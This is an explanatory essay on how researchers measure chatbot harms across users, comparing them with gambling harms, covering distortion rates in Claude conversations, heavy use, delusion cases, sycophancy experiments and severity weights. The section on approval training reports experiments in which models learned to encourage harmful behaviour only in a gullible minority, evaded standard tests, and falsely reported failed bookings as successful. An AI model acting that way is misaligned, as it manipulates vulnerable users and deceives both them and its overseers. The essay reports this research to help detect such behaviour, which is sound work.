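None of these percentages measures harm caused by ChatGPT. As OpenAI points out, distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some in distress. Someone already planning suicide may tell a chatbot about it, and the conversation may help, do harm or make no difference. To estimate the risk that ChatGPT adds, researchers would have to find out what happened to these people afterwards and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

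### Mild and severe distortion in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs ("reality distortion"), replace users' moral judgements with the model's ("value judgement distortion") or lead users to act against their own values ("action distortion"). A Claude model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. In a mild case of reality distortion, Claude might fail to correct a wrong statistic, while in a severe case it might confirm a delusion about a government plot.

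Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives approximate rates in its summary of the study. The last row of the table shows how often users seemed vulnerable, from ordinary stress to acute crisis.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
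| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Mild cases greatly outnumber severe ones. For reality distortion, these rates imply about 25,000 mild cases and 1,150 severe ones in 1.5 million conversations. The severe cases would therefore do more harm in total only if each were more than about 22 times as bad as a mild one. That threshold is 30 times for value judgement distortion and nearly 130 times for action distortion.

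These ratings describe the harm a conversation could do, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues also searched the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720), which is about one in ten of the moderate or severe cases of reality distortion. They found signs of regretted actions in 0.018% of all conversations (about 270). The true numbers are probably higher, because few people go back to a chat to complain about its advice.

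They did not run this check on the mild cases, so the risk in the largest group is unknown. If one in 35 mild cases of reality distortion ended the same way, the mild cases would produce as many of these outcomes as the moderate and severe cases together. As with the imaginary chatbot, how the harm is spread depends on the size of a small risk to a large group.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. But a common topic with a low rate can still account for many cases. In Anthropic's chart, business and finance had a rate of about 1.2% but made up 26% of conversations, so it contributed about three cases per 1,000 conversations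 on all topics. Relationships and lifestyle made up less than 8% of conversations, so it contributed at most about six. A developer that tested only relationship advice would miss many of the cases.

Distortion was also more common among vulnerable users, and its rate rose with the severity of their vulnerability. The same was true of users who were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. Some of this link may be artificial, because the same model judged both the user's state and the distortion from the same transcript.

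Even if the link is real, severely vulnerable users can't account for most of the cases. Moderate or severe action distortion alone appeared in about 0.9% of conversations, and severe vulnerability in about 0.33%. Even if every conversation with a severely vulnerable user had contained distortion, those conversations would make up little more than a third of the moderate and severe cases. This resembles the prevention paradox, but as in gambling, the resemblance depends on where the high-risk group begins. If the group also includes moderately vulnerable users, who appeared in another 1.8% of conversations, it could account for all the cases.

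The study's largest gap on this question is that, for privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations. The 1,150 severe cases of reality distortion might come from 1,150 people or from a few dozen who talk to Claude all day. The study's per-conversation rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly shares of users. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people rated caused the increase.

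### Heavy users

The first large studies of heavy chatbot users came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in early 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, on at least one day.

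Emotional use was very uneven even among about 6,000 of these heavy users. Most of them showed most of the cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. This is evidence of strong concentration, but it can't be compared directly with the top shares of gambling revenue. Phang and colleagues measured what fraction of each person's conversations was emotional, which doesn't show what share of all emotional conversations came from the top tenth.

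They also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from power users and the rest from a random sample of voice mode users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. So heavy use alone is a poor predictor of emotional involvement.

Occasional emotional use is much more common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Yet *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be right if many people confide in a chatbot now and then but use it mostly for other things.

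Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned participants to text or to one of two voice personalities, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. On average, participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT fared worst. They socialised clearly less, and showed clear increases in emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning use that is hard to control and disrupts other parts of life.

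The trial by Phang and colleagues provides the closest thing to a risk curve that exists for chatbots, and risk appears to rise with hours of use. But the trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, not the hours. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, and those who had been lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Distress may therefore cause heavy use, as well as or instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the average changes. With about 98 people in each tenth of the sample, it was probably too small to distinguish a straight line from a curve that steepens.

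To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of them. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so few were looking to it for company. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

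A change of 0.10 standard deviations would be hard for any one person to notice, but Rose explained why it could still matter. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve, and the loneliest 5% of a million users, or 50,000 people, are in serious trouble. If everyone became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, only about 40,500 people would still be above the threshold for serious trouble.

The trial also gives some evidence against a simple risk curve, because the effect of the break did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day. It was larger for those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. If that result holds up, this harm is mild and widely spread, and a developer would not find most of it by looking for people with the longest daily sessions. But the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it provides no evidence about the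 lightest users. Participants also had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI, and those most attached to a chatbot may have refused. Those who took part knew how long they had given up AI for, which could have affected their answers.

What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment with chatbots. Problematic use was rare, with only seven people (6.1%) scoring above the midpoint of the scale and nobody averaging as high as "somewhat agree". It correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used AI (0.44). People who had gone to AI for company or escape a year earlier were also more likely to have problems, and their emotional use explained more of this link than their frequency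 of use did.

Some of this result is built into the questionnaire. The scale that Suh and colleagues adapted counts using a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so people who use one to manage their feelings will tend to score higher. Some gambling surveys were circular in the same way. The study may also have lost some of the people at highest risk, since 74% of those who did not return for the follow-up had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

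### People who report severe harm

Surveys of a few hundred people will rarely include anyone with a severe delusion. Researchers who study the most serious harms therefore start with people who have already suffered them. This approach gives much more detail but doesn't measure risk.

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed their mental health. People described their own experience in 95 of the accounts and that of a relative, partner or friend in the other 90. Clinicians judged that 55% of the accounts described delusions. A third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, 17% mentioned the loss of a job, and four accounts described a death by suicide.

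These accounts don't point to a single kind of high-risk user. Only 23% mentioned intensive use. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so many apparently had none. The figure for the whole sample, 32%, is misleadingly low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. People who fill in a form about harm may also leave out relevant details, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences but never heard of the form. Morrin and colleagues say their findings don't show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

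Moore and colleagues studied a few cases in more detail by reading the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of all messages indicate possible psychosis or mania. The definitions differ, but the figures are far apart mainly because Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained delusions. Their percentage therefore describes how these conversations go and can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

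The logs show how heavy use and delusion can go together. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for about twice as long as they otherwise did. In 21% of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and these claims also tended to precede longer stretches of conversation. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may draw them out of the chatbot. Moore and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

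Researchers can also find severe cases in hospital and clinic records. Moore and colleagues describe a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These notes come from professionals who know the patient, but they miss people who never see a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist doesn't ask about chatbots. Calculating the risk per user would also require the number of patients who used chatbots and came to no harm.

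Cause is difficult to establish even in a single case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, says that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This is a reason for caution about estimates of how many users are affected, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, since the cases that worry clinicians are those where a chatbot agreed with a delusion that a friend might have questioned.

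The risk may also have changed since these cases occurred. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 variants of AI models on simulated users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

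### Where the comparison with gambling holds and fails

Some findings about gambling also apply to chatbots. In both cases, a minority of people account for much of the most intense use, and mild problems outnumber severe ones. The questionnaires are also related, since the scale that Suh and colleagues adapted derives from measures of behavioural addiction. Much like Delfabbro and King, its critics say that researchers should not treat intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of distress, lost control and damage to the person's life.

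Gambling researchers can measure the amount of use in money, but chatbot researchers haven't agreed on a common unit. Phang and colleagues used minutes, because people exchange messages at different rates by voice and by text. Suh and colleagues used how often a person opened their most-used chatbot. Zhao and colleagues used both daily time and the age of the account, with different results. Young adults' own sense of being dependent on AI doesn't match measures of time, according to *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026). Money lost in gambling is also part of the harm, whereas an hour with a chatbot may be spent on useful work.

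The harm from a chatbot depends on what it says as well as how long someone uses it. A programmer and a person with a growing delusion might each spend twenty hours a week with the same model and face very different risks. Gambling researchers can reduce this problem by drawing separate risk curves for lotteries and slot machines. Separating uses is harder for a chatbot, because a single conversation can move from help with a spreadsheet to talk about a divorce. An update can also change how the chatbot responds, so a risk curve from one year may not fit the next.

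A gambling company earns more from customers who lose more, so its accounts show who its heaviest users are and how much it depends on them. A chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same for one hour of use as for a hundred, though the hundred hours cost the developer more to provide. Subscription revenue therefore shows almost nothing about how concentrated use is. Flat pricing also gives the developer less direct reason to encourage very heavy use, although heavy users may be less likely to cancel, and advertising would reward the time they spend.

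Chatbots also differ from gambling in that the people most at risk may also have the most to gain. Gambling gives people pleasure, but it isn't used to treat problem gamblers. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting-list group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research suggesting that companion chatbots may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress. It also describes a trial in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming than word games. Developers who count only the harms to vulnerable users will overstate how much those users would benefit from losing access.

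Nobody has published a risk curve for a clearly defined chatbot harm across the whole range of users. Developers have much of the data they would need. Phang and colleagues linked automated ratings of conversations to individual accounts, and for some users to survey answers, without anyone reading the conversations. But they had both survey answers and enough English conversations for only about 400 people. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, a random group of that size would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of suicidal planning.

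## What do average results hide, and what do tests of extreme cases hide?

Suppose a chatbot raises the wellbeing of 99% of its users by 0.2 points on some scale and lowers that of the other 1% by 10 points. Average wellbeing rises by about 0.1 points (0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.098), so a developer who looks only at the average will conclude that the chatbot helps its users slightly. Another chatbot that raised every user's wellbeing by 0.098 points would have the same average effect and harm nobody. The first chatbot's average effect would stay positive until nearly 2% of its users were losing 10 points each.

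Researchers can look at individual outcomes as well as the average, but a trial of 1,000 people will include only about ten who are prone to this harm. If half the participants are in a control group that doesn't use the chatbot, only about five of those ten will use it. If another 3% of people have a terrible month for other reasons, such as a bereavement, the researchers can expect about 15 bad outcomes in the control group and 20 in the chatbot group. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

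### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a real average of this kind. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population, and each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby. The eight groups differed in whether GPT-4o was instructed to be especially careful, whether it was instructed to be specific, and whether it had personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

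In the second survey, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, people with very severe problems were the least likely to say they had followed the advice, but 62% still did.

However, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. People who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation and 0.02 points lower at the second survey. The 95% interval for the later figure ran from 0.07 points lower to 0.04 points higher, so the researchers found no lasting effect.

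That interval is compatible with serious harm to a minority. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a fall of 2 points would be a very bad outcome for one person. If the advice lowered the scores of 1% of people by 2 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02, the difference that Luettgau and colleagues observed. Even if 3% of people were harmed this much, the fall in the average would be within the interval. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

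Because averages can hide individual harm, Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse. About 6% to 8% of each group did, with little difference between the groups. This is better evidence than the average, and it makes a very large effect unlikely. But the hobby group had only about 240 people at the second survey. A rate of 7% is about 17 people, and chance could easily have made it 13 or 21. The study was therefore too small to detect whether the advice made an extra 1% of people ill.

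Everyone in the trial also talked to GPT-4o, which creates the same problem that Rose described in a population where everybody smokes. If talking to a chatbot harms some people whatever the topic, the hobby group would include such people too, and the comparison would show no difference. Many people's symptoms get worse over any three weeks, so the 6% to 8% may have nothing to do with chatbots, but the researchers couldn't check this without a group that used no chatbot.

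For ethical reasons, they also had to filter out the replies most likely to hurt anyone. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every reply, and GPT-4o replaced any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards, they judged that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these. Instructing GPT-4o to be careful made no clear difference to the rate.

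The trial is therefore good evidence about one filtered conversation between a chatbot and an ordinary adult, usually about an everyday problem. Luettgau and colleagues say that its results are very difficult to generalise to more vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot over long periods.

### How training on average approval can harm a minority

Training a model to raise an average can also cause harm. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. This training makes replies that earn approval more likely. Because a model can respond differently to different people, it gets the highest average rating by giving each kind of user whatever they approve of, even when it is bad for them.

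In an invented example, 98% of users who ask about their drinking approve of honest advice 80% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice only 40% of the time, but approve of encouragement to drink 90% of the time. Average approval is 79.2% if the model is honest with everyone, and 80.2% if it encourages only the 2% to drink. Most users notice no change, and the developer sees a small improvement in average approval.

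Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on that training can produce this result. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In one set of conversations, the chatbot played a therapist and users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. The simulated users rated the chatbot with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on new rounds of these ratings. At first, every user rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to give in to the temptation and sometimes advising them how.

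Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The model received background implying that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two users who differed only in their described character. The model could learn to do this without any mention of gullibility, as long as something in the background distinguished the two groups.

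Standard tests did not reveal the change. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of flattery and toxic language on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored the same as before training. The test questions may have contained none of the cues that the model had learned to associate with gameable users. To find the change, a developer would have to suspect that such a group existed and then test the model on conversations with those users.

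The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, yet it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The original training had taught it to say that the booking had succeeded. After the filtering, it stopped making this false claim but began to talk users out of booking.

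The users in this experiment were simulated, and their background made the gameable ones easy to recognise. The experiment shows that training on approval can lead a model to single out a minority, but not that any released chatbot does this. Williams and colleagues found that approval training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also describe a study with real people, done at about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

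Users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment potential" to cover the three kinds of distortion they looked for in Claude conversations. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds. The researchers also examined a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer and so can score a chatbot's replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, in tests on invented prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

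A thumbs-up records how someone feels at the time, and some people never learn that a reply misled them. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had apparently adopted a false belief still held it, and few expressed regret. Those users had no reason to press thumbs-down. People who sent messages Claude had written for them were quicker to regret it, but they might already have rated the conversation by then.

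These findings don't show that Claude learned to target anyone. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some may simply like having decisions made for them, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. But a developer that trained only on such ratings would reward some of the conversations it most wants to prevent.

### The same advice for different users

Judging the same reply for several kinds of user can show what an average hides. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe for Whom?* with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask. They also recruited people with professional experience in health care or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt,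 chronic illness and isolation.

OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each client. The replies scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable clients they scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with all three chatbots and on both subjects. For clients of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about 4, but financial advice scored close to what it did for a generic user.

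An average would hide most of this. If nine in ten users had low vulnerability and an average score of 5.5, and the other one was highly vulnerable and had a score of 3, the overall average would be 5.25. That is slightly better than the score for a generic user, even though one user in ten would be getting unsafe advice.

Real users may say something about themselves when they ask for advice, which could lead to better replies. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it remained about a point below the score for a generic user. Choosing the wrong facts doesn't seem to have been the problem. The researchers asked professionals which facts mattered most and asked regular chatbot users which ones they would mention. On health, the two top-five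 lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common. (On money, they had 3.75.)

The remaining gap may exist because five facts are too few, or because the chatbots used them poorly. It may also exist because o3 lowers its score for any advice to someone who is ill, isolated and in debt, however good the advice is. The researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they had no replies from human advisers for comparison. They suggest relying on the direction of the result more than on its size. A fall of two points is therefore a reason for experts to look at these replies, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many people the advice would hurt.

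*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) takes a related approach with a test called U-SafeBench, which assumes that the chatbot knows the user's profile and measures whether its replies are safe for that person. The paper reports that the 20 widely used models in the test failed to act safely by this standard. Getting the models to reason step by step improved the results, but most remained too unsafe for real use. Reasoning this way also can't help much when a user hasn't provided a profile.

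Giving a chatbot more information about its users may help them, but it also has risks. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6%). They were also slightly better off at the second survey than those who received advice without personalisation. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, information about users enabled the model to single out the gameable ones. Whether such information protects vulnerable people depends on what the developer has trained the model to do with it.

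### What tests of crises miss

A developer worried about vulnerable users might spend its whole budget on challenge tests, which are pre-release tests built from cases chosen because models tend to fail them, typically conversations about suicide methods or delusions. Every conversation in these tests can involve someone at risk, which solves the problem of the trial with only ten vulnerable people. But the tests provide no information about users outside the chosen cases.

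The example at the start of this section can also be reversed. Suppose a chatbot handles crises so well that 1% of users gain 10 points of wellbeing each, while the other 99% lose 0.2 points each. Among a million users, the people in crisis gain 100,000 points in total and everyone else loses 198,000. The chatbot would get excellent results in every crisis test while making its users worse off on average. Few users would notice a loss of 0.2 points, so the developer probably wouldn't learn about it from complaints either.

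Sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users too much, may be a real harm of this kind. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the *Science* study that Tappin quotes. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also tested the models on thousands of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former boss's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

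Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed the average rating, compared with the critical ones.

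| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply.

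The effects remained after Cheng and colleagues accounted for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. Neither changing the reply's tone nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to their judgements of the dispute. Some factors, such as seeing the adviser as objective, made the effects stronger, but the researchers concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. If they are right, a test limited to people in crisis would miss most of those affected.

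Asking users whether they were satisfied would not reveal the harm either. In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, by about 9% to 15%. They were also more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them. A developer could therefore release a more sycophantic model, see its ratings improve and pass all its crisis tests. (OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT for excessive flattery in 2025.)

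The effect on willingness to repair was only about a third as large in the live chat as in the first experiment, and the smaller figure is the better guide because the live chat is closer to ordinary use. But nobody outside the dispute had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation. Nobody knows whether the effect fades by the next morning or grows when someone asks the same chatbot about every argument.

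### Harm compared with what?

Tappin accepts that the experiments were well designed, but argues that they don't show whether sycophantic chatbots do harm overall. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was told to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people upset about a quarrel would otherwise have consulted an adviser like that, and many would have talked to a spouse or friend, who might well have taken their side. The finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do has the same limitation, because the people in the comparison were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

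The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues say one was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as support. The difference between the two groups therefore combines any harm from flattery with any effect of criticism. The table would look the same if the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the critical one made people more apologetic.

Tappin uses an experiment on loneliness to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. People spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. GPT-3 therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. A chatbot might look harmful compared with time spent with friends or family, which the experiment did not test. Tappin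 also points out some weaknesses in the experiment's design and analysis.

The same objection applies to the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. They didn't find out whether discussing a problem with GPT-4o was better than keeping it to oneself, or worse than telling a friend.

However, Tappin also says that no comparison is correct for every purpose, and developers often have a narrower question than society does. Society's question is whether people are better off with chatbots than without them. A developer choosing between two versions of a model wants to know which will leave its users better off, and a comparison of more and less sycophantic models provides the right kind of evidence for that. Cheng and colleagues' experiments have a weakness here, because no developer would release their critical chatbot, which was told to condemn the user. A more useful experiment would compare the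 current model with a version the developer might release.

The broader question matters when a developer considers refusing a whole kind of conversation, because users will then turn to other sources of advice, which will vary. Suppose a chatbot takes the user's side in 50% of the disputes where the user is wrong. A user who would otherwise ask a friend who does so in 90% of them gets more honest advice from the chatbot, but a user who would otherwise ask a sister who does so in only 20% gets worse advice. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the friend and the sister take the user's side in 55% of cases on average. The chatbot therefore looks slightly better than the people it replaces, and the average again hides the users who are worse off with it.

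Tappin therefore wants researchers to find out what chatbots are replacing, and for whom. They could use time diaries or run more trials like Zhao and colleagues', in which people gave up AI for a while. But people's accounts of what they would have done are unreliable, and digital records miss whatever happens offline. The alternatives may also change as chatbots spread, since friends may be less available to talk if they are using chatbots too.

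## How much should one severe harm count against many mild ones?

A developer that knew exactly how many people each harm affected would still have to decide how much worse a severe case is than a mild one. It could calculate how much worse a severe case must be for the severe cases to outweigh the mild ones in total, and use surveys to estimate roughly how much worse it is. But philosophers disagree about whether to add up the cases at all.

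### The break-even rule

Severe cases carry the larger burden of harm when

number of severe cases × severe weight > number of mild cases × mild weight

Dividing both sides by the number of severe cases and by the mild weight gives the break-even rule:

severe weight ÷ mild weight > number of mild cases ÷ number of severe cases

If there are 50 mild cases for every severe one, the severe cases do more total harm only if each is more than 50 times as bad as a mild one. This rule is easier to apply because it requires only ratios. Two people can agree that a delusion is at least 100 times as bad as an uncorrected statistic without agreeing on how bad either is.

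For reality distortion in Claude conversations, the break-even ratio is the 22 given earlier (1,300 ÷ 60). Anthropic also gives a rounded range of 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for mild distortion, which would put the ratio anywhere from 19 to 26, but that range covers all three kinds of distortion. The ratio is about 17 for dependence on Claude and 8 for emotional attachment to it. (Anthropic treats those two as conditions that make distortion more likely, not as harms in themselves.)

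Most people would probably say that confirming a delusion is more than 22 times as bad as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. But the comparison must also include moderate cases, of which there are about five for every severe one. If a moderate case is five times as bad as a mild one, a severe case must be about 48 times as bad as a mild one to outweigh the mild and moderate cases together.

Rating errors also affect the break-even ratio. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. But moderate cases are so much more common than severe ones that small errors matter. If the classifier rated one in 20 moderate conversations as severe, more than a quarter of the conversations it rated severe would be moderate. The break-even ratio for the truly severe conversations would then be about 30.

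All these ratings describe the harm a conversation could do, so a developer also has to consider how often that harm happens. If a severe conversation is ten times as likely as a mild one to hurt someone, the injury needs to be only 2.2 times as bad for severe and mild conversations to do equal total harm. If mild conversations almost never hurt anyone, the severe ones do more total harm under almost any weighting.

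### Where severity weights come from

The Global Burden of Disease project gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death), the reverse of the health utility scale. Multiplying the weight by the number of people who live with the condition for a year gives the years lost to disability. Adding the years lost to early death gives the total burden in disability-adjusted life years.

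*A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to find a weight. In direct elicitation, people judge a description of the condition. They may say which of two conditions is worse, which was the main method in the project's 2013 round, or answer a time trade-off question. Someone who thinks ten years with a condition are worth eight in full health would give up two years in ten, so the weight is 0.2.

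In indirect elicitation, researchers ask people with and without a condition about their own health, rather than asking anyone to judge a description of the condition. They match the two groups on age, income and other risk factors, allow for other illnesses, and attribute the remaining difference in reported health to the condition.

The table compares the weights for the mildest and most severe forms of some conditions.

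| Condition | Mildest form | Most severe form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.523 | 17 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.123 | 0.570 | 4.6 |
| Depression | 0.145 | 0.658 | 4.5 |
| Gambling, low-risk and problem gamblers in Victoria | 0.13 | 0.44 | 3.4 |

None of these ratios reaches 22. Acute schizophrenia, with a weight of 0.778, exceeds it, but is still only 26 times as bad as mild anxiety. Because the scale stops at 1, a year of any condition can be at most 33 times as bad as a year of mild anxiety.

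The ratio can be larger when one case lasts longer than another. A month of acute psychosis is equivalent to losing about 23 days of healthy life, and a day of mild anxiety to losing 0.03 days, a ratio of nearly 800. A developer therefore has to know how long each harm lasts, which is rarely clear from a single conversation.

### Two sets of gambling weights, two answers

The ratio of 3.4 for gambling comes from direct elicitation. A survey in Victoria found nearly nine low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler, so by the break-even rule low-risk gamblers bear more of the total harm. The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* attributed 50% of the harm to low-risk gamblers and 15% to problem gamblers.

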